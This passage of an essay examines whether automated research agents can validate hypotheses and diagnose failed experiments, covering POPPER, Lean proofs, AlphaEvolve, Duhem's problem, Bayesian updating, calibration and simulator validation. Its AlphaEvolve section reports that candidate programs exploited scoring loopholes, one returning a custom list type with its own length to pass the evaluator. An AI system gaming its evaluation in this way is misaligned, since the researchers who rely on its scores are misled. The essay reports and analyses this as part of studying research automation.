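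Huang and colleagues allowed an error rate of 10%, which lowers the threshold to 10. In their published run on ZAP70, a test for physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which left the product at 0.5. A comparison of gene activity across tissues gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. A third test returned no p-value, and a fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, which fits the formula if the missing result counted as a p-value of 1.

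### How POPPER performed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which draws on peer-reviewed research in six fields, including sociology and economics. They also used two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. To test the gene hypotheses, POPPER could search 22 data tables with about 85 million records. The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data to remove any real relationships. The table gives the percentage of false hypotheses that each version validated, where the target was 10%.

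| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes the tests are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early. POPPER's rate of false validations was close to the target on every dataset. Huang and colleagues say it stayed below 10% on all of them, but it was slightly higher on DiscoveryBench, by an amount well within the variation between runs. POPPER validated 64% of the true hypotheses in DiscoveryBench, 58% of those about interleukin-2 and 59% of those about interferon-gamma. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER wrongly validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, so the arithmetic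 alone doesn't protect against an agent that designs or runs the tests badly.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, all with doctorates or working towards them, also did the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and their success at finding true hypotheses were close to POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, though a study of nine people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result is still useful evidence against the claim that present machines can't do this kind of work without people. The task was narrow, though, because the data already existed and somebody had already stated the hypothesis.

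With a 10% error rate, a false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of passing, but most of the hypotheses that pass could still be false. Suppose a language model generates 1,000 hypotheses about interleukin-2, of which 50 are true. At the rates Huang and colleagues measured, POPPER would validate 29 true hypotheses and about 78 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its validated hypotheses would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce that share but miss more true hypotheses. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the share of false findings to future work.

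### Where the ambiguity goes

POPPER's guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid, even given all the earlier tests. An agent can break this condition by choosing the wrong statistical test or misreading the output. Huang and colleagues found that misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, accounting for 35.9% of them. Calculating a p-value also assumes that the measurements are accurate. If a faulty instrument reads high for every treated sample, the p-values will be tiny and the e-values will multiply into seemingly overwhelming evidence for an effect that doesn't exist.

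The guarantee also requires that the language model's training be independent of the data POPPER tests. This is hard to ensure with well-known public datasets, because the model has probably trained on papers that analyse them. Hiding the data from the agent doesn't help much if the model can recall which genes stood out. It may then propose tests that others have already found to succeed, and their p-values no longer measure how surprising the results are. A laboratory that collects fresh data for each test largely avoids this problem.

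The guarantee also requires that if ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2, each test's own null hypothesis must be true. The comparison of gene activity across tissues doesn't clearly meet this requirement. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells and some other immune cells, and T cells also make interleukin-2, so a tissue with many T cells will tend to show high activity for both, whether or not one regulates the other. The p-value of 0.0088 may be valid evidence of a correlation, but that correlation could come from regulation or from differences in the number of T cells in each tissue. The same test would also give low p-values for many other genes that are active mainly in T cells.

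POPPER's e-values address the possibility that a run of good results was luck. They don't show whether a real correlation comes from regulation or from a shared cell type, and POPPER assumes that its relevance check will keep out tests with this ambiguity. That check is also a judgement, but a language model makes it. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests using the same instructions as the model. They considered 77% of the tests strongly implied, while the model passed 85%, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.55). Tests that did not follow from the hypothesis accounted for 17.2% of the failures.

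The measured error rates probably miss some of the errors caused by correlations that come from shared cell types. Shuffling the data destroys these correlations along with all the others, so they are unlikely to appear among the false hypotheses. The shuffled data also no longer match anything the model learned in training. A harder test of POPPER would use real data on genes that correlate with interleukin-2 but do not regulate it.

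But moving the ambiguity is still progress, because it can turn a vague question like "Does ZAP70 regulate interleukin-2?" into one a program can answer, such as "Does the correlation survive within a single cell type?" Better still, a laboratory could switch off ZAP70 in T cells and measure how much interleukin-2 they make. That experiment also rests on assumptions, such as that switching off the gene doesn't simply make the cells sick, but the laboratory can test those too. Human scientists also eventually accept assumptions they haven't tested. Nothing in POPPER's design requires a person to find the assumption that matters, though POPPER doesn't show that a program can always find it, especially when an experiment simply fails.

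### Proofs, programs and what the user meant

Some fields have much better ways to check a result than asking one language model to judge another's work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, argue that discoveries by AI are most trustworthy when a separate verifier determines what counts as a discovery. Such verifiers are rare in the systems they surveyed, most of which do machine-learning research. Of 24 systems, developers had released the code for 83%, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Nine systems ran a closed loop, and only one of those, which predated language-model agents, had a check inside the loop that outsiders had validated. The sample is small and covers only what developers had made public, so it is better evidence about current practice than about what is possible.

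Mathematics has the best verifiers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a program writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. King describes AlphaProof, a system that learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

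An accepted proof is about as unambiguous as feedback can be. A failed search for a proof is less clear, because the statement may be false or the program may need more time, and these require different next steps. But a failed search cannot cause the kernel to accept a bad proof.

Mathematicians don't always check proofs formally. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. A group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context. A proof assistant could in principle check the proof, but it wouldn't explain why the result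 matters.

The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, by writing that for every number n there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but if p and q are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 5 − 11 is 0. Any two different primes larger than n then satisfy the condition if p is the smaller, and the statement means little more than that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would accept a correct proof of this weaker statement.

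A program could catch this mistake by trying a few pairs, provided it could look up whether 5 and 11 should count. For a famous conjecture, the answer is in any textbook. Checking is harder when the intention isn't written down anywhere or the user hasn't fully worked it out.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs that solve a given problem. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which runs and scores each candidate program. Language models propose changes to the code, and the search builds on the candidates that score well. AlphaEvolve has been used to find arrangements for the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If the evaluation function checks every distance exactly, a valid arrangement of N spheres proves that N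 is possible, and nobody needs to trust the program that found it. But if the function allows for rounding errors, a candidate might score higher by including an extra sphere that overlaps its neighbours very slightly.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The participants found new results in their own fields and published several papers, but they also found that high scores often came from loopholes. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but one candidate program got around that by returning a new kind of list with its own definition of length. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. A search that rewards high scores will find whatever produces them, including mistakes in the scoring.

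Besides closing loopholes, researchers had to design scores that guided the search. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The score counted whole cuts, so it didn't show whether the search was getting closer to using one fewer. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would guide the search better, but in this problem a solution that slices 99% of the edges may be very different from one that slices them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The score then had to both guide the search and define success, and a change that made it better at one could make it worse at the other.

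Bäuerle and colleagues call this repeated revision of the goal "intentmaking". They conclude that AlphaEvolve works better as an instrument that experts steer than as an autonomous assistant. That fits what their participants did, but they didn't compare expert steering with a fully automated alternative, and they had designed the interface around human steering. Their software already did part of the work of defining the goal. An assistant drafted the evaluation function from a short description, and some participants preferred correcting its draft to writing out what they wanted. A separate critique agent caught many common loopholes before a run began, though others emerged later.

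Better software will probably catch more errors. It may also get better at guessing what a mathematician wants from a short description, leaving her little to do except say when the guess is wrong. But if she changes her mind after seeing the results, no check against her original statement can reveal that. Even so, she might need to step in only once or twice in a project, and nobody would have to read the thousands of candidates in between.

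Most sciences don't have a check this good for the steps in between. As King says, a proof can show that a prediction follows from a model, but only experiments can show that the model describes the world. When an experiment contradicts the prediction, a proof checker can't show why.

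## Can a procedure work out why an experiment failed?

When a chemist predicts that a mixture of powders will turn into a certain compound at 900°C, her hypothesis is that the compound can exist. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the furnace reaches 900°C, that the ingredients are pure and that the diffraction instrument works. If the compound doesn't appear, the hypothesis or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

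The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out this problem in the 1900s, and Duraisamy's failed synthesis is a recent case of it. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem gives the example of Otto Wiener, who wanted to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam and its reflection should produce alternate bright and dark bands. No bands appeared. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's claim by making brightness depend on the average potential energy instead.

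Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor can't dissect his patient, so he has to guess the cause of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

A laboratory is somewhere between the two. The chemist can't separate her hypothesis from every assumption at once, but she can test the furnace without her compound in it, or send the powder to a different diffraction instrument. John Stuart Mill's methods are nineteenth-century rules for finding a cause by comparing cases. John Norton remarks in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that they are still the most important idea for people who diagnose faults in cars and computers. The best known is to change one thing and keep the rest the same, which a program that controls the equipment can also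 do.

Astronomers can't swap the parts of the solar system, so they are more like Duhem's doctor. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) compares two cases from astronomy. In the 1840s the orbit of Uranus didn't match the one astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from its predicted position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculated one, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

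Astronomers still face this kind of choice. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (Reynolds, 2018) describes measurements of 21 spiral galaxies by Vera Rubin and her colleagues. If most of a galaxy's mass is where its light is, matter far from the centre should orbit more slowly, but the measured speeds stayed roughly constant at greater distances. Either the galaxies contain a great deal of matter that gives off no light, as most physicists believe, or something is wrong with the laws of motion or gravity at that scale.

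Duhem thought that physicists decide by "good sense". After Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem says that Biot could logically have saved the theory by changing some other assumption, but that doing so would have been unreasonable. He admits that good sense is vague, that two physicists may each claim to have it, and that vanity interferes with it. Karl Popper, whom Reynolds quotes, likewise thought that the investigator has to guess which part is wrong, perhaps helped by testing some of the parts separately.

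Good sense is more a name for the ability to work out why an experiment failed than an account of how that ability works. If it were the whole answer, it would be a strong argument for keeping people involved. Gillies agrees with Duhem about good sense but treats it as a starting point for analysis. He also points out that Duhem himself had rather little of it. As a physicist, Duhem rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and relativity.

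Quine's claim is much wider than Duhem's, though philosophers often combine the two as the "Duhem-Quine thesis". Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argues that experience tests our beliefs only as a whole, including mathematics and logic. He says a person can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. Duhem limited his thesis to physics, and to the group of assumptions behind a particular prediction. Gillies agrees with Duhem that the group is limited. The astronomers who worked on Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

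The difference matters here because neither a program nor a chemist can check the whole of human knowledge after every failed synthesis. If a useful diagnosis required that, nobody would ever have made one. Duhem's smaller group at least gives them a list to work through. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position doesn't imply that a scientist can always rescue a hypothesis by making adjustments elsewhere. A scientist who blames the furnace, for example, has to accept the result when somebody tests it.

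### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a program a way to spread the blame over several assumptions instead of picking one. Suppose that a laboratory gives a probability of 0.6 to the compound being able to form and, independently, 0.9 to the furnace being calibrated. If the compound can form and the furnace is good, the chance of seeing no product is 0.1. If the compound can form but the furnace is off, it is 0.8. If the compound can't form, it is 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

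The laboratory runs the synthesis and sees no product. Before the run, the probability that the compound could form and the furnace was good was 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The probability that the compound could form and the furnace was off was 0.06, and the probability that the compound couldn't form was 0.40. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a failure in that case gives 0.054, 0.048 and 0.40, which add up to 0.502. The compound can form in the first two cases, so the probability that it can form is now (0.054 + 0.048) / 0.502, or about 0.20.

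Now suppose that another laboratory has the same view of the compound but gives its furnace only a 0.5 chance of being calibrated. Call this laboratory South and the one that trusts its furnace North. For South, the three numbers are 0.03, 0.24 and 0.40, and the probability that the compound can form falls only to 0.27 / 0.67, or 0.40. Both laboratories saw the same result and calculated correctly, but South's probability that the compound can form is twice North's.

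A control run can bring them closer together. Each laboratory uses its furnace to make a compound that chemists already know how to make. The run succeeds with a probability of 0.95 if the furnace is calibrated and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose the run succeeds in both laboratories.

| | North: compound can form | North: furnace calibrated | South: compound can form | South: furnace calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
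| At the start | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After the failed synthesis | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| After the successful control | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The control did not involve the new compound, but its success lowered both laboratories' belief in the compound because it made a furnace fault a less likely explanation for the failure. It also halved the gap between their beliefs. More successful controls would nearly close that gap. A second would bring the laboratories to 0.13 and 0.16, and if both became certain that their furnaces worked, they would agree on 0.13. A program could order these runs and do the arithmetic without help.

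The control can't change the 0.6 that both laboratories started with. A chemist who began 90% sure that the compound could form would still give it a 47% chance after the failure, even if she trusted the furnace completely. The result also depends on the 0.1, which is how often a good furnace fails to make a possible compound. That rate varies with the recipe. If an uncertain recipe raised it to one half, two laboratories that started at 0.6 and trusted their furnaces would end at 0.43 instead of 0.13.

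Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem. Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, holds that probability theory rationally constrains how each belief should change when evidence tests the beliefs only as a group. The summary of his 1979 paper on PhilArchive describes a historical example in which a failed prediction hardly lowers a scientist's confidence in the central theory. That can happen if the scientist trusted the theory much more than the auxiliary assumptions. Bayes' rule can therefore explain why astronomers kept Newton's theory after their predictions of Uranus's orbit failed.

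Bayesians have claimed to solve Duhem's problem, the question of which hypothesis to blame when an experiment fails, which earlier philosophers left open. Deborah Mayo discusses this claim in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and isn't persuaded. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that reconstructing the problem in Bayesian terms doesn't show which hypothesis a scientist *ought* to blame. Michael Strevens makes a related criticism in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian solution.

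The complaint has some force. North and South each use Bayes' rule to update their old beliefs, and if those were foolish, the new ones may be too. But Mayo also says that scientists regularly tackle such problems and often enough solve them, and the control run plausibly shows how. Both laboratories learned something new about their furnaces. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes the same point without Bayesian probabilities, arguing that scientists can also rate an auxiliary assumption by how well it has stood up to testing.

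The starting probabilities needn't be guesses either, because a laboratory can base them on its past failures. The A-Lab's researchers attributed only four of their 17 failures to an unstable compound. A laboratory with that record has reason to be slower than North to abandon a target after one failed run. A program could keep and update such a record, but somebody or something has to work out what caused the old failures before they can help explain new ones.

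### How to tell that an instrument works

The control run tests the furnace only if the ingredients for the known compound are pure and the diffraction instrument can recognise the product. A laboratory can test those conditions too, but those tests also rely on other assumptions.

The sociologist Harry Collins made a more troubling version of this argument in *Changing Order* (1985). He had studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built their own bars and found nothing. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but nobody knew whether that meant finding waves or finding none, and they needed a good detector to learn which. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that no experiment could break it and that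 the physicists reached agreement partly by social means, such as deciding whose work to take seriously.

If Collins is right, a machine that only runs tests will get stuck in the same circle. People would then be needed to end the argument, though not because they are better at working out why an experiment failed.

Scientists usually break the circle by calibrating the instrument, which means testing it on something with a known answer, as the furnace control does. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars to see if the bars could detect them. Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial signal is enough like the real one, which was part of what the physicists disagreed about. Weber could say that real gravitational waves had a different shape from the pulses. The furnace control has the same weakness. If the known compound forms at 700°C and the new one needs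 900°C, a furnace that never gets above 800°C will pass the control and still ruin the experiment.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He pointed out that the critics had not relied on calibration alone. Weber analysed his data with a different method from theirs, one that was worse at finding the artificial pulses but that he thought suited real waves. So some critics ran his method on their own data as well, and still found nothing. Weber had also reported signals that arrived at the same moment in his detector and another group's, when in fact the clock times on the two records were more than four hours apart. Franklin concluded that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, whatever social pressures were also at work. (Gravitational waves do exist. Physicists detected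 them in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments.)

I think Franklin has the stronger argument, at least for the furnace. A laboratory worried about the gap between 700°C and 900°C can check whether silver melts in the furnace at about 962°C, as it should. That test doesn't depend on the ingredients of the control compound or on the diffraction instrument. It has its own assumptions, such as that the metal is silver, but a furnace fault would go unnoticed only if it gave misleading results in several unrelated tests at once. Corey Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, suggests treating auxiliary assumptions as tools that can be more or less reliable, rather than as premises that are true or false. The chemist only needs to show that the furnace is reliable enough at the temperature she cares about.

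Franklin listed many strategies for checking a result, but held that no single strategy or fixed combination guarantees that the result is correct. A machine could carry out each strategy. It would still have to decide which doubts were worth taking the time to check, as the physicists did when they ran Weber's method on data they thought they had already analysed properly.

### The search for the Higgs boson

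The search for the Higgs boson shows how far physicists can take this kind of checking. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, requires this particle to explain how other elementary particles have mass. In July 2012, two groups using separate detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) uses the discovery to argue that physicists can keep Duhem's problem under control in practice.

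They write the problem as follows. Let T₁ be the theory that the Higgs boson exists, T₂ a rival theory, and A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on the auxiliary assumptions. The physicists observe what T₁ predicts:

T₁ and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ predict the observed result.

Duhem's worry is that the rival can predict it too, if its defenders replace one assumption with an altered version, A₃*:

T₂ and A₁ and A₂ and A₃* predict the observed result.

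The physicists respond by testing A₃ by itself, under many different conditions. If it passes, they can rule out A₃*. Defenders of the rival theory then have to use the same assumptions as everyone else, and with those assumptions its prediction doesn't match the data. Because all the theories are tested with the same detector and data analysis, their defenders can't each choose the assumptions that suit them.

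Physicists had tested some of the assumptions, including much of the known physics of particle collisions, long before the LHC existed. They could test others while it ran, because its experiments had enough redundancy to check one measurement against another. Earlier machines had also narrowed the range of masses to search. CERN's previous collider had ruled out a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV (a unit that physicists use for mass), and its precise measurements of other particles implied, if the Standard Model was right, that the mass was below 157 GeV. The LHC experiments found the new particle at about 125 GeV and saw it decay in two ways, each at about the predicted rate.

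None of the assumptions is exactly right, so each carries a margin of error, and Mättig and Stöltzner say that physicists have to test these margins too. If a group thinks it knows a particle's energy to within 1% but is off by 5%, its data may seem to fit a wrong theory or contradict a right one. Even after these tests, the calculation never brings a rival's probability to exactly zero. Both groups had met physicists' convention for claiming a discovery, with signals five standard deviations above what they would expect without a Higgs boson.

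Mättig and Stöltzner think that Duhem's good sense is too vague for experiments this large. At best, they say, it might serve as an umbrella term for the detailed strategies that Franklin describes. Their view is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate diagnosis, because it replaces a mysterious talent with specific strategies, many of which programs already carry out.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying the example of the Higgs boson search to a chemistry laboratory. The Standard Model predicted how the Higgs boson would be produced and how it would decay once its mass was known, whereas chemists often can't predict how long a reaction should take. CERN also spent decades and a great deal of money on the search. A laboratory that makes hundreds of compounds can't test every assumption behind each one, so it must choose which ones to test, and a program that chooses badly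 will waste time checking a furnace that was working properly.

Mättig and Stöltzner also set aside faulty cables and switches. They accept that such errors happen, but don't think that philosophers who believe strongly in Duhem's problem would want to base their argument on them. For an automated laboratory, though, these errors matter most. The people running the A-Lab need to know whether the robot dropped the powder, not whether a determined sceptic could save a theory by changing the laws of optics.

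### Causes that nobody listed

The furnace calculation allowed for only two reasons why a possible compound might not appear. Either the furnace wasn't working properly, or the run was one of the 10% that fail even in a good furnace. Suppose instead that an ingredient evaporates before it can react. The control compound doesn't contain that ingredient, so the control succeeds.

If North and South repeat the synthesis with the same recipe and it fails again, they will become more confident in the wrong answer. Their probabilities that the compound can form will drop from 0.15 and 0.25 to about 0.04 and 0.15, because they treat the second failure as independent evidence when it has the same cause as the first. POPPER's e-values would not fix this, since they guard only against chance results.

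King's check on whether even the best hypothesis predicted the data well worked for the yeast genes, but it fails here. The hypothesis that the compound can't form predicts every failure with certainty, so it passes the check even when it is false.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for causes that nobody has listed. Suppose that North sets aside a 20% chance that an unlisted fault in the recipe will always stop the compound from forming, and that the control won't reveal it. After the first failure and the successful control, its probability that the compound can form is then 0.31 instead of 0.15. After a second failure with the same recipe, it is 0.25 instead of 0.04. A laboratory with the higher estimate is less likely to abandon a good target. But it is unclear where the 20% should come from, and although it gives North a reason to keep looking, it doesn't suggest looking for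 an evaporating ingredient.

Weighing the sample before and after heating might reveal the missing mass. The diffraction pattern might also reveal it, if careful analysis showed that the products contained too little of one element. The laboratory would have noticed the problem if it had made a measurement that it didn't need for testing any of its existing hypotheses.

In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Hu Cang (2026) tested whether AI agents do this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the equation behind an invented system with three inputs and one output. The output fell smoothly as one input rose, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range. The starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, an agent could propose equations and choose two new points to measure. Software then ranked the equations with a formula that rewards a good fit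 and penalises extra adjustable numbers.

Points chosen at random would have landed in the peak region in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one. Sonnet found the right equation in seven trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in none.

The agents' sensible approach made them do worse than chance. Adding a peak to an equation worsened its score until there was evidence for one, so the leading equations all left it out and agreed about the region where the peak was. They disagreed mostly at one end of the range, so GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring there, trying to separate curves that differed by less than the noise. Adam also chose its experiments to separate competing hypotheses. Quine thought that when scientists revise their beliefs, they prefer simplicity and try to disturb as little as possible, and here those preferences helped to hide the peak.

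Once Sonnet had measured the peak properly, it usually worked out what was going on. In a larger set of 64 trials, it measured inside the peak region in 32 and solved 11 of those, including all ten in which it measured at three or more positions there. The main difficulty was therefore stumbling on the anomaly early enough to follow it up, rather than revising the equation.

A very simple procedure, repeatedly measuring in the middle of the widest gap, would have helped. Cang found that it reached the peak region in all 32 trials. It had the advantage of knowing which input mattered, and it doesn't write equations, so it can't substitute for a scientist. But it shows that a procedure can find something nobody listed by taking some measurements where no current hypothesis predicts anything interesting. The LHC groups do this deliberately. Mättig and Stöltzner describe searches there that don't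 test any model a theorist has proposed, and they see these as one way to deal with alternatives nobody has thought of.

Working out why an experiment failed is harder in a real laboratory than in an invented system with three inputs. Researchers could measure the humidity, the age of the ingredients, the wear on the grinding tool and thousands of other things, but they can't spread their measurements evenly over all of them. A person who works in the laboratory has a rough sense of which might matter. A program would need something similar, perhaps from records of past faults or from a language model trained on accounts of many of them.

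Noticing an anomaly is also different from explaining it. The peak in Cang's test surprised the agents, but peaks are a familiar idea, and so is evaporation. Evaporation was missing from North's list because nobody had typed it in, and a language model with some knowledge of chemistry could suggest it as soon as the sample came out too light. I suspect that most unlisted causes in a working laboratory are already known to science, and that a longer list would include them.

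Mercury was a different case. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy in its orbit well and had a list of possible causes, but the right one wasn't on anybody's list because it required a new theory of gravity. A calculation over the listed hypotheses therefore couldn't have given it any probability. King traces attempts to make programs invent their own concepts back to Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO in the 1970s and 1980s, and he considers the problem unsolved.

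Giving up a principle that everyone takes for granted does seem to be a different kind of task, and it is reasonable to doubt that any present machine can do it. But people don't have a procedure for it either, and very few ever manage it. Duhem had warned that physicists might one day have to give up such principles, yet when Einstein did so, Gillies reports, Duhem denounced relativity as an aberration of the German mind. A laboratory that wants to know why its powder didn't react will rarely need to question principles this basic, and keeping a chemist involved would not supply the ability to do so.

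## What a simulation result can and cannot settle

A research loop can test far more ideas in a simulator than in a laboratory. The A-Lab, for example, used computed energies to choose its targets. But a bad score poses the same problem as a failed synthesis, because the fault may lie in the idea or in the simulator. A good score can also be wrong, and people may not notice until someone tries the experiment.

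Anyone who relies on a simulation needs to know whether the code solves its equations correctly, whether those equations describe the real process, and whether a match with past measurements is a good enough reason to trust a prediction about something new. Engineers usually call the first check "verification" and the second "validation".

A program is well suited to verification because it can run the simulation code on a problem with a known exact solution and compare the answers. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that verification can provide a high degree of confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck.

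A simulation can have correct code and match past data well, yet still predict badly. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the example of an object in a hot medium, which warms up and then cools as the medium cools. O'Hagan's simulator uses the formula θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), which rises and then falls, as the real temperature does, but gets the cooling wrong. He fitted it to 91 early measurements, taken between times 0.1 and 1. The fitted curve stays within 5% of the true one over that period, but it then predicts a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, whereas the real temperature peaks at 12.2 at time 2.2.

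### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. The paper discusses models of groundwater and rock, some of which governments wanted to use to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. It uses "verify" to mean "show to be true", so its claim applies to the whole model and not just the code.

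They think that people can prove things only in closed systems, such as mathematics, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside the proof can interfere. A groundwater model is open. It needs a figure for how easily water flows through the rock at every point, but hydrologists have measurements from only some places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model uses. To measure every point, they would have to dig up the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions.

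When a model disagrees with observations, hydrologists face Duhem's problem: they have to work out which assumption is to blame. Oreskes and colleagues think that agreement puts them in a worse position, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out, often without anyone being able to tell. Concluding from a good match that the model is true is a logical mistake, like concluding that it is raining because a woman who said she would stay at home if it rained is at home.

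Some modellers try to guard against this by tuning a model on part of their data and testing it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fits the test data poorly, so the modellers adjust the settings again, and the test data become part of the tuning. They also cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the forecasts was accurate. Five studies is a small sample, but all of the models had fitted past data well enough for somebody to use them.

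The logic is sound, but it applies to every general claim about nature, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can verify, in their sense of the word, that silver melts at about 962°C. So the argument gives no special reason to distrust simulators, or to prefer a person's reading of them to a program's. They say confirmation is a matter of degree, and the degree depends partly on how open the system is. A laboratory can rerun a furnace under nearly the same conditions, which nobody can do with an aquifer.

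The usual reply is that a model can be useful without being true, as long as it is adequate for a stated purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. A research loop might need its simulator only to rank a thousand candidates well enough that the top 50 include a good one. That is much easier than predicting each candidate's yield, and a laboratory can check it by testing a sample from different parts of the ranking.

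Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of this reply. Researchers working on the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, suggested that a model only needs to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues responded that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and asked who decides what level of accuracy is acceptable. Those are good questions about the purpose, but they don't show that a model can't serve it. It can still be hard to find out whether a model is adequate, because there may be few observations of the real system and models can be opaque (Parker 2024, *Model Evaluation*).

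### Calibrating a simulator that is wrong

Most simulators have settings that nobody knows in advance, such as the rate of a reaction. Calibration means adjusting the settings until the output matches measurements. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for the simulator being wrong even at its best settings. In a simple form, it assumes that

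observation = simulator at setting θ + discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy, unlike noise, is a systematic gap between the simulator and the real process, and it can vary with x, the condition the experimenter controls.

Suppose a simulator predicts that a machine's output is θx, where x is the effort put in. A laboratory measures outputs of 1.9, 3.6 and 5.1 at x = 1, 2 and 3, without noise. The real process is 2x − 0.1x², but the laboratory doesn't know this. The table shows two settings of θ and the discrepancy each needs to match the measurements.

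| x | Real output | Simulator at θ = 2 | Discrepancy needed | Simulator at θ = 1.7 | Discrepancy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | −0.9 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 10 (not measured) | 10 | 20 | −10 | 17 | −7 |

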